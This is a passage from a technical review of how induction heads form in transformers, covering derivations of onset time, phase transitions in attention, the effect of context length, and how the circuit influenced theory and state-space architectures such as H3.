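Here F is about 0.08, I is positive and measures how much each symbol reveals about the next, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly log N. Because of the factor H_N, β usually grows faster. Once β is large enough, the softmax functions make the loss fall steeply. The time to onset is therefore proportional to N / log N, so going from 256 to 1,024 symbols makes it about 3.3 times as long.

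Gibson and colleagues tested the account by removing the slope for δ. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last symbol so that it no longer helped predict the next one, leaving the statistics of the rest of the sequence unchanged. The theory predicts that β should still grow in proportion to training time t, while δ, whose growth now depends on β, should grow as t². Both predictions held in the reduced network.

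This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the change affected one specific slope and left the task otherwise almost the same. The N / log N scaling also held in a more standard two-layer transformer without its first perceptron. Its training used plain gradient descent with momentum and a loss that counted only the final prediction. If the loss counts every position, as in language models, the theory gives 2N / (log N)², which still means about 2.6 times as many updates at 1,024 symbols as at 256. More elaborate optimisers and other ways of encoding position add effects the theory doesn't cover.

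### Three directions among thousands

Muşat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using an item–label task like Reddy's, in which only one pair in the context contains the query. Training moves their simplified transformer in only 19 directions, although the model has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the item and label vectors. For D = 64, that is about 115,000 weights.

The proof uses symmetry. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must then also stay the same under rotation, which rules out almost every change to the weights. For instance, a matrix can learn to compare two items for equality, but not to favour a particular item. Since all weights start at zero, they keep this restricted form throughout training.

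Three directions form the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers trained only these three, the head formed slightly sooner than in the full network, so the other 16 don't help it form.

With N pairs in the context, the three parts develop in a fixed order:

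1. Output of the retrieved label takes a time proportional to N. With even attention, the network retrieves an average of everything in the context, and the correct label makes up a share of about 1/N.
2. Matching takes a time proportional to N². The correct label is still only a small part of what the second layer retrieves, and the item it must match is only a small part of what the first layer has written there.
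3. Attention to the preceding item comes last, but soon after matching, because by then it lowers the loss substantially.

The total time to onset therefore grows quadratically with N, so doubling the number of pairs makes onset take about four times as long. The order agrees with the freezing experiments of Bietti and colleagues. The proof also requires perpendicular vectors, continuous training on the average gradient, and a query that always refers to the last pair.

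The difference from N / log N comes from the task. In a Markov chain with ten symbols, a longer sequence contains more occurrences of the current symbol, so the share of useful positions stays about the same. The item–label task always has exactly one useful pair, so every additional pair is a distraction.

A follow-up by Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the symmetry argument to any number of layers and heads. The extended argument covers a broad class of tasks in which the model predicts a token from a list of short blocks, including matches on several tokens and chains of lookups. For two layers with one head each, the paper proves that weights that start within a set of 28 directions stay there. Only experiments show that ordinary random weights move towards these directions.

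This version also includes pairs that the model can memorise. A fourth direction stores them and develops first, which leaves the induction head with less to learn from. Let f_r be the share of rare tokens, which have no stored partner, and f_v the share of common tokens that have an unusual successor in the current text. "Alan", for example, usually precedes "Turing", but in some texts it precedes "Baker". Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

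f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its previous value. With 10% rare tokens and 10% unusual successors, only 19% of the gradient remains. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large. This gives a reason why the rare items, variable labels and bursty sequences of Chan and colleagues favoured in-context learning. It also supports the view that repetition affects timing, although Musat and colleagues don't derive an onset time from these gradients.

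Predicting which heads will form the circuit is harder. In a network with three layers and one head per layer, any two layers can form an induction circuit. Musat and colleagues varied two starting weights and found sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. Whether a circuit formed sometimes depended on another circuit's starting weights as well as its own. The circuit in layers 1 and 2, for example, formed only if a weight belonging to the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started large, probably because the competing circuit suppressed a third one.

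### Phase changes and phase transitions

Researchers often use "phase change" and "phase transition" as synonyms, and Aoyama and colleagues do so explicitly. Physicists use "phase transition" more narrowly, for a point where the best solution changes non-smoothly as some quantity varies. The transition is exact only in a limit, such as an infinitely large system. A loss that depends on a product of parameters can drop abruptly during training without a phase transition in this sense.

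In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for a true phase transition in the first half of the induction circuit. They studied one layer with a single head that must output the previous token at every position. They varied the number of training sequences, P, and calculated the most probable attention pattern for each P, based on how well a pattern fits the data and how likely it is before training.

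With softmax attention, attending evenly to the whole sequence is the best solution up to about 300 sequences, and attending to the previous token is best beyond that. Both patterns are separate local optima on both sides of the boundary, so the best solution jumps from one to the other, which physicists call a first-order transition.

With linear attention, by contrast, the head contributes nothing when there is very little data. With more data, it starts to attend evenly through a second-order transition, in which the solution changes continuously but with a kink. Its preference for the previous token then develops gradually, without another transition. As a result, the loss falls quickly, levels off, and then declines slowly.

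Lavie and colleagues trained networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the results closely matched the predictions. Every run with softmax attention reached the best solution, but some with linear attention did not, and the comparison excludes those. The theory covers only the previous-token head, in a task that rewards it directly, and Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the natural next step. They also point out that a formula for onset time, such as N², is not evidence of a phase transition rather than a smooth change, since both can have a definite time scale.

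They conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention comes without warning and is intrinsically unpredictable from what one can observe. This conclusion is about finished networks trained on increasing amounts of data, so it doesn't rule out warning signs within a training run. In the reduced network of Gibson and colleagues, β and δ grow steadily during the plateau, and in Xu's models the participation ratio rose before the induction heads formed.

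Most language models see new text at every update, so data and training time increase together and their effects are easy to confuse. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models, which fill in missing words, on fixed datasets of different sizes. For each size, they evaluated the snapshot with the lowest loss on held-out text. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared only in models trained on enough data, and they emerged over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes.

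A real experiment of this kind can show a sharp change but not a phase transition in the strict sense. Catteau and colleagues therefore also analyzed a simplified attention layer that must find the one informative token in a sequence. As the number of sequences N and the dimension of the tokens D go to infinity, the test error has a kink at certain values of N/D. If the informative tokens have several features of different strength, the heads can learn them one after another, starting with the strongest. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous for this problem, though simulations support it.

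These results make it plausible that some abrupt changes during training reflect the amount of data processed so far, and would occur with any good optimiser. They don't establish this for induction heads in language models, where the dependence on batch size suggests that optimisation matters a great deal. At a context length of 1,024, models with a batch size of 512 had trained on about eight times as many tokens at the onset as models with a batch size of 16. If the amount of text alone determined the onset, the two token counts would be equal.

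### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

The fitted formula and the derivations make opposite predictions when the context grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens, symbols or pairs:

| | Data | What a longer context adds | Updates to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Web text | More predictions and more repeated pairs | 2.4 times fewer |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains with ten symbols | More occurrences of every symbol | 3.3 times more |
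| Muşat and colleagues | Item–label pairs with one match | More wrong labels | 16 times more |

One difference is that the derivations use the gradient averaged over all possible data, which a longer context cannot make more accurate. In ordinary training, each update estimates the gradient from a limited sample, so the estimate is noisy. Longer texts enlarge that sample. Sixteen texts of 64 tokens provide about 1,000 predictions, and sixteen of 1,024 tokens provide about 16,000. The effect of batch size supports this explanation, because a larger batch also provides more predictions per update but leaves the task unchanged.

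Noise is probably only part of the explanation. According to the formula, making texts four times as long while keeping the number of tokens per update fixed reduces the number of updates by about 29%. Tokens in one long text therefore help more than the same number spread across short texts. The obvious candidate for the cause is repetition. As web text lengthens from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the average frequency of repeats rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and their reliability from 0.07 to 0.14, so repeated pairs become about five times as common. In the item–label task, the number of useful pairs stays at one.

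The derivations isolate a difficulty that also exists in natural text, where a longer context contains more positions that the head must learn to ignore. As Aoyama and colleagues note, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts delayed the onset in an artificial recall task. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this difficulty becomes the dominant effect in language models too, once additional tokens no longer make the gradient much more accurate and repetition grows more slowly. The small gain between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens fits this explanation, and some of their runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens show signs of a later onset, but they present it only as plausible.

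If the derivations are right, the formula applies only to contexts short enough for the benefits to outweigh the drawback. One could test this by lengthening the context in natural text while keeping the number of predictions per update and the rate of repetition fixed. Induction heads should then take more updates to form, as they do in the derivations.

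## What the theory took from the circuit and what it did not

Theorists who studied onset timing were trying to explain the induction circuit itself. Many other theories of in-context learning had different starting points, and a few explain important features of in-context learning without any attention heads. The best evidence of the circuit's influence is how theorists introduced their problems, which tasks they chose, what they measured, and how they later described the link to the circuit. This evidence is imperfect because researchers can cite a paper out of courtesy or leave out a real influence.

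### The "Rosetta stone" hope

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be a "Rosetta stone" for three fields. The original stone carries the same decree in three scripts, and scholars used the Greek text to decipher the hieroglyphs. The three fields are mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the circuits inside a model; the study of learning dynamics, which describes how training changes the weights; and research on scaling laws, which relates the loss to the amount of data, computation and parameters without looking inside the model.

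"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates temperature, volume and pressure without following individual particles. It likens circuits to the particles and notes that statistical mechanics connected the two levels in physics. The phase change was the first case Olsson and colleagues knew of in which circuits explained a feature of the loss curve. It was also convenient to study because it happens in small models, takes up a short stretch of training and involves an ability that many researchers cared about.

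They also suggested starting points for theorists. One was the 2013 solution for deep linear networks, in which training strengthens separate paths through the network that one might regard as circuits. Another was the geometry of the loss, because they thought the phase change must correspond to a very large feature of it.

Later research took up both ideas, though this paper may not have prompted it. Explanations of sudden onset use the same kind of product loss as the 2013 work, whose first author, Andrew Saxe, also worked on the clamping experiments. Hoogland and colleagues studied the geometry of the loss.

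The link to scaling laws developed least. The closest theory that Barez and colleagues describe is the quantisation model of 2023. In this model, a network learns many separate abilities, each possibly in one jump, but the total loss falls smoothly because some abilities are useful far more often than others. This could explain why most jumps leave no visible bump, but the model does not describe the circuits behind the abilities.

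### Four questions for each theory

If the hope was right, the circuit should have helped theorists, and we should have learned something new about language models from their theories. The first two questions in the table are about what theorists took from the circuit, and the last two are about what they produced.

| Theory | Would researchers have posed the problem without the circuit? | Did the circuit supply the variables? | Did a prediction pass a test? | Did it predict anything about real language models? |
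|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | Yes | No | Yes, on artificial text | Only in general terms |
| Data properties | Yes | No | Yes, on handwritten characters | In general terms; results from fine-tuning agree |
| Gradient descent | Yes | No | Yes, in small regression models | No |
| Sudden onset | Yes in general, but not for this circuit | Mostly | Yes, by fixing parts of the circuit | A larger vocabulary should delay the heads (untested) |
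| Markov-chain stages | Probably not in this form | Yes | Yes, about how far back the first layer looks | No |
| Transience | Yes | In some two-layer networks | Yes, including ways to prevent it | Long training might weaken the ability (no direct test) |
| Onset timing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the fitted formula but not the derivations |

The answers in the first column are judgements about what would have happened without the circuit. They are most reliable where researchers posed the problem without using it. Xie and colleagues published the Bayesian account a month before the first description of induction heads, and Chan and colleagues studied data properties without citing that description. The evidence on sudden onset is mixed. Garg and colleagues noticed plateaus in regression without looking for a circuit, but nobody would have asked how previous-token attention, matching and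 copying interact without knowing that they were the circuit's parts.

The last column is the weakest because few of the theories made a specific prediction about language models that anyone has tested, although almost all of them made a successful prediction about the small networks they were designed for. The main exception is the formula for onset timing, which was fitted to measurements of language models. The derivations from small networks predict that a longer context has the opposite effect to the one in the formula.

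### A small target with known parts

Several experiments would have been impossible without knowledge of the circuit, and this is the strongest argument for its influence. Singh and colleagues could clamp parts of a network only because they knew what the finished heads do, and Bietti and colleagues needed the same knowledge to track what each weight matrix had learned.

Knowing the finished circuit also helps researchers track its formation while the loss is flat. Barez and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a number that tracks a mechanism continuously as it forms, even before the model's behaviour changes. Researchers usually derive this number from the finished mechanism and then calculate it for earlier snapshots of the model. In the work on induction heads, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching both serve as progress measures.

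The influence is especially clear in the work of Lavie and colleagues, who write that the emergence of induction heads motivated their study. They took the first half of the circuit as their task and described the head's attention pattern with two numbers, which physicists call order parameters. One measures even attention to the whole sequence, and the other measures attention to the previous token. In their theory, these numbers also account for the shape of the loss as the amount of data increases.

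The theory connects a circuit to the loss through a calculation, though so far only in one-layer networks. This comes close to what Olsson and colleagues had in mind with their comparison to statistical physics.

Although the circuit's parts were known, the theorists still used unrealistic training data, namely Markov chains, random vectors or lists of labelled items. This simplification probably explains much of the disagreement about the effect of context length.

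### Accounts with other roots

The theories that draw least on the circuit explain few-shot learning. They started from GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples, and they use methods from statistics and optimisation. Raventós and colleagues compared transformers with ideal predictors, and Akyürek and colleagues compared them with regression methods. Both comparisons can be made without knowing which heads produce the behaviour.

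The gradient-descent account is compatible with the 2022 paper, despite an apparent conflict, because the two results concern models trained on different tasks. Olsson and colleagues discussed mesa-optimisation, the idea that a trained model might contain an optimisation algorithm of its own, and reported no evidence of it in their models, which were trained on text. Nine months later, von Oswald and colleagues described small transformers, trained only on regression, that carried out something very close to gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. They suggested a link to induction heads, but they had developed their theory from the algorithm, not from the heads.

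The two lines of research can still look like separate subjects. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) groups about 200 papers by whether they concern a model's layers, its training or the text it generates. Farid gives the formation of induction heads as an example of an abrupt change in training. The discussion of how a stack of layers can imitate training covers the gradient-descent account but does not mention induction heads.

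Research on transience provides the clearest case of an explanation that does not need the circuit. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* sorts earlier work by whether it describes what strategy a model uses, when the model uses it or how the model carries it out, and gives induction heads as an example of how. The paper itself addresses why a model learns these strategies at all. It uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a goal under limited resources. The resulting formula predicted how the time to fading grows without reference to any circuit, and Turnbull and Simon later derived fading for models with no attention at all.

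Gautam Reddy, who had reduced the induction head to two parameters, co-wrote the rational analysis. He and his co-authors knew the mechanism well and chose a level of description that leaves it out. Their choice is evidence that some features of in-context learning can be explained without circuits, but not that work on circuits had no influence on their thinking.

### Whether the first measure favoured copying

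Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how the loss changes over a text instead of by few-shot accuracy. They considered this measure more general because it did not depend on their choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it could not isolate particular behaviours. Later retraining experiments showed that the sudden rise in measured in-context learning comes mostly from copying, so the measure was less general than they intended.

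The score probably had little direct effect on the theory, since most theorists measured accuracy, regression error or the distance from an ideal prediction instead. The score's influence is easier to see in studies of language models, such as *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which used a version of it.

The circuit may have influenced theorists more than the score did. Most work on sudden onset, Markov chains and onset timing uses tasks that a model can solve by finding an earlier match and using what followed it. This makes the analysis manageable but leaves out tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. Minegishi and colleagues had to change Reddy's task to study such tasks.

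Even so, the circuit can't be the only reason for this focus. The Omniglot task also allows copying, but it did not come from work on the circuit. Research on regression, where copying rarely helps, also continued throughout the period.

Some later papers also state the claim more firmly than the 2022 paper did. Lavie and colleagues describe induction heads as "essential for a variety of [in-context learning] capabilities in LLMs". That fits copying and perhaps some classification tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that it is too strong for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

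### Recall tests for new architectures

The circuit influenced engineers soon after the 2022 paper. That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two recall tasks to improve state-space models, which at the time were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language. These models process a text with a running summary of limited size, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

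In the "induction head" task, a special marker appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

and must answer "2". Existing state-space models did poorly on both tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to solve them. In simplified form, it computes

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

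where Q, K and V correspond to the queries, keys and values of attention. The shift brings information about the previous token to the current position. When the model reads "2", multiplying the shifted key by the value lets "2" into the memory because "a" came just before it. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by Q releases "2". The shift thus plays the role of a previous-token head, and the multiplications do the matching.

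The table shows accuracy in percent for two-layer models on the recall tasks. The last column shows the perplexity on web text of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
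| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from 0.19 nats for S4D to 0.02 nats. This is good evidence that the tasks revealed a real weakness, although they don't rank all models correctly. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but predicted web text better. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces nearly disappeared when both models included two ordinary attention layers, with H3 reaching a perplexity of 19.6 and Gated State Spaces 19.8, both better than the transformer.

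Fu and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with the argument that such tasks account for most in-context learning in transformers, but they again leave out its reservations about large models. They cite a different source for associative recall. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) instead credits Olsson and colleagues with introducing that task, and describes it as a popular way to compare architectures that takes little compute. Its experiments use a harder version with several questions per sequence, building on 2023 work by Arora and colleagues, who published *Zoology* that year.

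The name "induction head" also spread to tasks that test different abilities. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) lets any token in the sequence be the one to match, as in the original definition. It proves that a state-space model can always solve this version, but not that a model would learn the solution through training. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) uses the same trigger in all training and test sequences, so a model can store the trigger in its weights and never learn to match arbitrary tokens. The special marker in the task of Fu and colleagues allows the same shortcut.

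### Architectures that mix in the previous token

The smeared keys in the 2022 paper gave every head direct access to the previous token. Many later architectures do something similar with a short convolution, a weighted sum over the current token and a few before it. According to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), the convolutions in the widely studied designs Mamba, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet follow H3. The 2022 paper therefore influenced them indirectly, through the recall tasks.

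The idea also has an older source. Allen-Zhu separately mentions Primer, a 2021 transformer design that applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values. At least one group therefore arrived at this change without the circuit.

Allen-Zhu's own version, the Canon layer, adds to each vector a weighted sum of itself and its three predecessors:

new h_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_1 h_(t−1) + w_2 h_(t−2) + w_3 h_(t−3)

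Each dimension of the vector has its own learned weights, and the layer can be placed at up to four points in each transformer block. The stated reason for adding it is that using attention only to look at neighbouring tokens is wasteful. A previous-token head uses attention in this way, but the layer can also serve many other purposes.

In transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, Canon layers raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6% to 62.4%. The models with these layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score, though the comparison also included a change in how the model encodes position. The layers add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters. Two much larger open models have since added short convolutions. One of them, Marin, has 535 billion parameters and applies a short convolution to its keys, which is also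 where the 2022 experiment mixed in the previous token.

These gains do not show that the layers help because of induction heads. In an earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), even Canon layers with random weights brought large improvements, so the model does not need to learn a precise copy of the previous token. Easier access to nearby tokens could help with many things, such as assembling words from fragments.

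The later results also show a limit of short recall tests. Allen-Zhu trained models that used recurrent layers instead of attention, and they matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. But all of them did worse than transformers of the same size at finding a person's birth year in 500 tokens of background text. Fu and colleagues' tasks had only 20 or 30 tokens, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence about recall in longer texts.

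### Published judgements

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., April 2026) argues for a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics. It says that discoveries from mechanistic interpretability have "deeply influenced" this theory, and lists the emergence of induction heads as one of three examples. It also says that interpretability gives theorists well-defined things to explain, whereas much of classical theory relied on very simplified models of data.

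For induction heads, Simon and colleagues cite three papers, by Bietti and colleagues, Reddy, and Nichani and colleagues. All three belong to the work on sudden onset and Markov chains, where the table above also shows that the circuit had a strong influence. Simon and colleagues do not claim that the circuit inspired the Bayesian or gradient-descent accounts. They also consider interpretability largely qualitative so far, and want theory to explain when interpretability's assumptions hold. Since they are arguing for cooperation between the two fields, they have some reason to emphasise how each has benefited from the other.

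In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues assess the exchange from the perspective of interpretability. They say the smeared-key experiment influenced methods more broadly, and they describe it as a forerunner of gradient routing, which confines the learning of chosen concepts to particular parts of a network.

To explain why abrupt changes happen, they turn to two theories from outside interpretability. One is a theory of movement between saddle points, which grew out of work on deep linear networks. The other is singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of the loss affects learning. They caution that the link between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

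They are also cautious about forecasting. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and then look for signs of it in earlier snapshots. Nobody has yet used measurements of the loss geometry to predict a transition before it happened, either. The fitted formula for induction heads does give forecasts, but it uses training settings rather than measurements of the model's internals.
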